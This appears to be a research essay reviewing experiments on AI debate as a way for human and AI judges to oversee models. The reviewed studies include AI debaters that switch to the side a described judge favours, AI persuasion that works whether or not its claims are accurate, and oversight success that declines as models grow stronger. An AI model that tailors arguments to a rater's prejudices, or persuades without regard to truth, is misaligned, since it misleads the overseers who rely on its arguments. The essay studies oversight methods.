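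The results look different when we sort the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right. We calculated the counts below from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues published.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that judges corrected | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right first answers that judges abandoned | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. It did better overall because judges who started with the right answer were less likely to be talked out of it.

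This matters for judges who already know a subject well. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers that judges correct, and h is the share of right answers that they abandon, then

change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − ha

With the debate figures, debate leaves accuracy unchanged when the judges' starting accuracy, a, is about 75 percent. If the same rates held for a more expert group that started at 85 percent, debate would make that group less accurate.

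Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. After a debate, judges who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 62 percent of the time if their confidence had been low, but only 33 percent of the time if it had been above 70. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, corrected 42 percent of those confident mistakes, though the difference from debate wasn't significant. A developer worried about prior beliefs would most want to correct these judges' mistakes, and the study found no evidence that debate does this better than consultancy.

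### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates while role-playing the human judges, based on their age, politics, education, beliefs about COVID-19 and other traits.

| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, without a persona | 70.7% |
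| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66.1 percent of the time with a persona and 67.9 percent without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5 and 70.1 percent would agree about 61 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that debate overcomes human prejudice. The paper suggests that judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI, but it doesn't explain why a persona should help.

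In a later experiment, debate entrenched some AI judges' false beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic, then had them judge debates on related claims. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when its assigned belief was true, but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when the belief was false. With false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7 to 5.6 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model interpreted that instruction.

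The same researchers tested people on ten unfamiliar topics, such as 3D-printed organs, where prior beliefs are likely to be weak. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). But the debate judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some might have improved just by guessing again. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6 percent is reliably better than guessing.

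### Persuasion without regard to truth

A debate gives the judge little protection if the more persuasive model wins whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, on how persuasive current models are. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

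The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many returned for a second experiment after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

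| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in opinion compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | – | 13–14 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

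The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

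These correlations don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy while holding everything else constant. The topics were also matters of policy, on which neither side was simply true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares true and false claims more directly and finds that arguing for the truth helped models less than it helped people. The paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

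When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. That decline would not help a developer who records a rater's choice as soon as the rater has read the arguments.

### What an opposing advocate changes

Defenders of debate can reply that each person in these experiments heard from only one persuader. In a debate, an opponent is always there to challenge a false claim.

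The COVID-19 study supports this reply. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51 percent of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, but only 15 percent of the time in debate, where an opponent defended the right answer. However, an opponent also weakens good arguments. Consultants who were right persuaded 75 percent of the judges who disagreed with them, while debate corrected only 45 percent of wrong first answers. A single advocate would therefore be better if the developer already knew the right answer, but in that case the developer would not need a judge.

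*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) presents evidence that more persuasive debaters can make judges more accurate. According to Rahman and colleagues, its non-expert human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy on reading questions. But the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see, so the debate gave judges information they lacked. Carro and colleagues write that when debaters have no such advantage, debate has not consistently done better than letting judges answer directly.

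An opponent may also offer less protection as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate in that comparison, but the rate fell for every method as the supervised system became stronger. Equal word limits would at least stop one side from winning simply by making more claims. Carro and colleagues allowed their debaters 100 words per turn.

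### Debates about values

Debate is supposed to work because a lie is easier to refute than to defend, but in a moral disagreement both debaters may be telling the truth. For example, one can show that a bike lane would prevent injuries, and the other that it would make shops harder for disabled drivers to reach. If the rater changes her mind, we again have no reference answer to check whether her new judgment is better. A debate also makes her choose a side, whereas the Habermas Machine would look for a statement both sides could accept.

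Debate may still help with value questions by correcting relevant factual errors and making sure the judge hears both sides, which was one of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. Accuracy on COVID-19 claims tests whether debate corrects factual errors, but it can't show how a judge should weigh injuries against access.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had already tried debate on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They first asked four models for their own answers, then described a judge who would probably disagree and let the models choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

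If an AI debater learns that a rater distrusts immigrants, it may choose the position she already favours or appeal to her distrust instead of challenging it. Assigning the two sides in advance would stop the debater from choosing its position, but not from appealing to her prejudice.

The actual judge was another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective. When both sides argued at the same time, 84.5 percent of its verdicts on a given question favored the same position, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part, though some positions may have been easier to defend. The debaters also won more often when they argued for positions that matched their stated beliefs. This advantage could help a judge if a model's moral views are sound, but it could equally spread the model's biases.

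Carro and colleagues (2026) describe this as the only debate experiment to have used subjective questions. They plan to study such questions separately, using other measures like bias and fairness.
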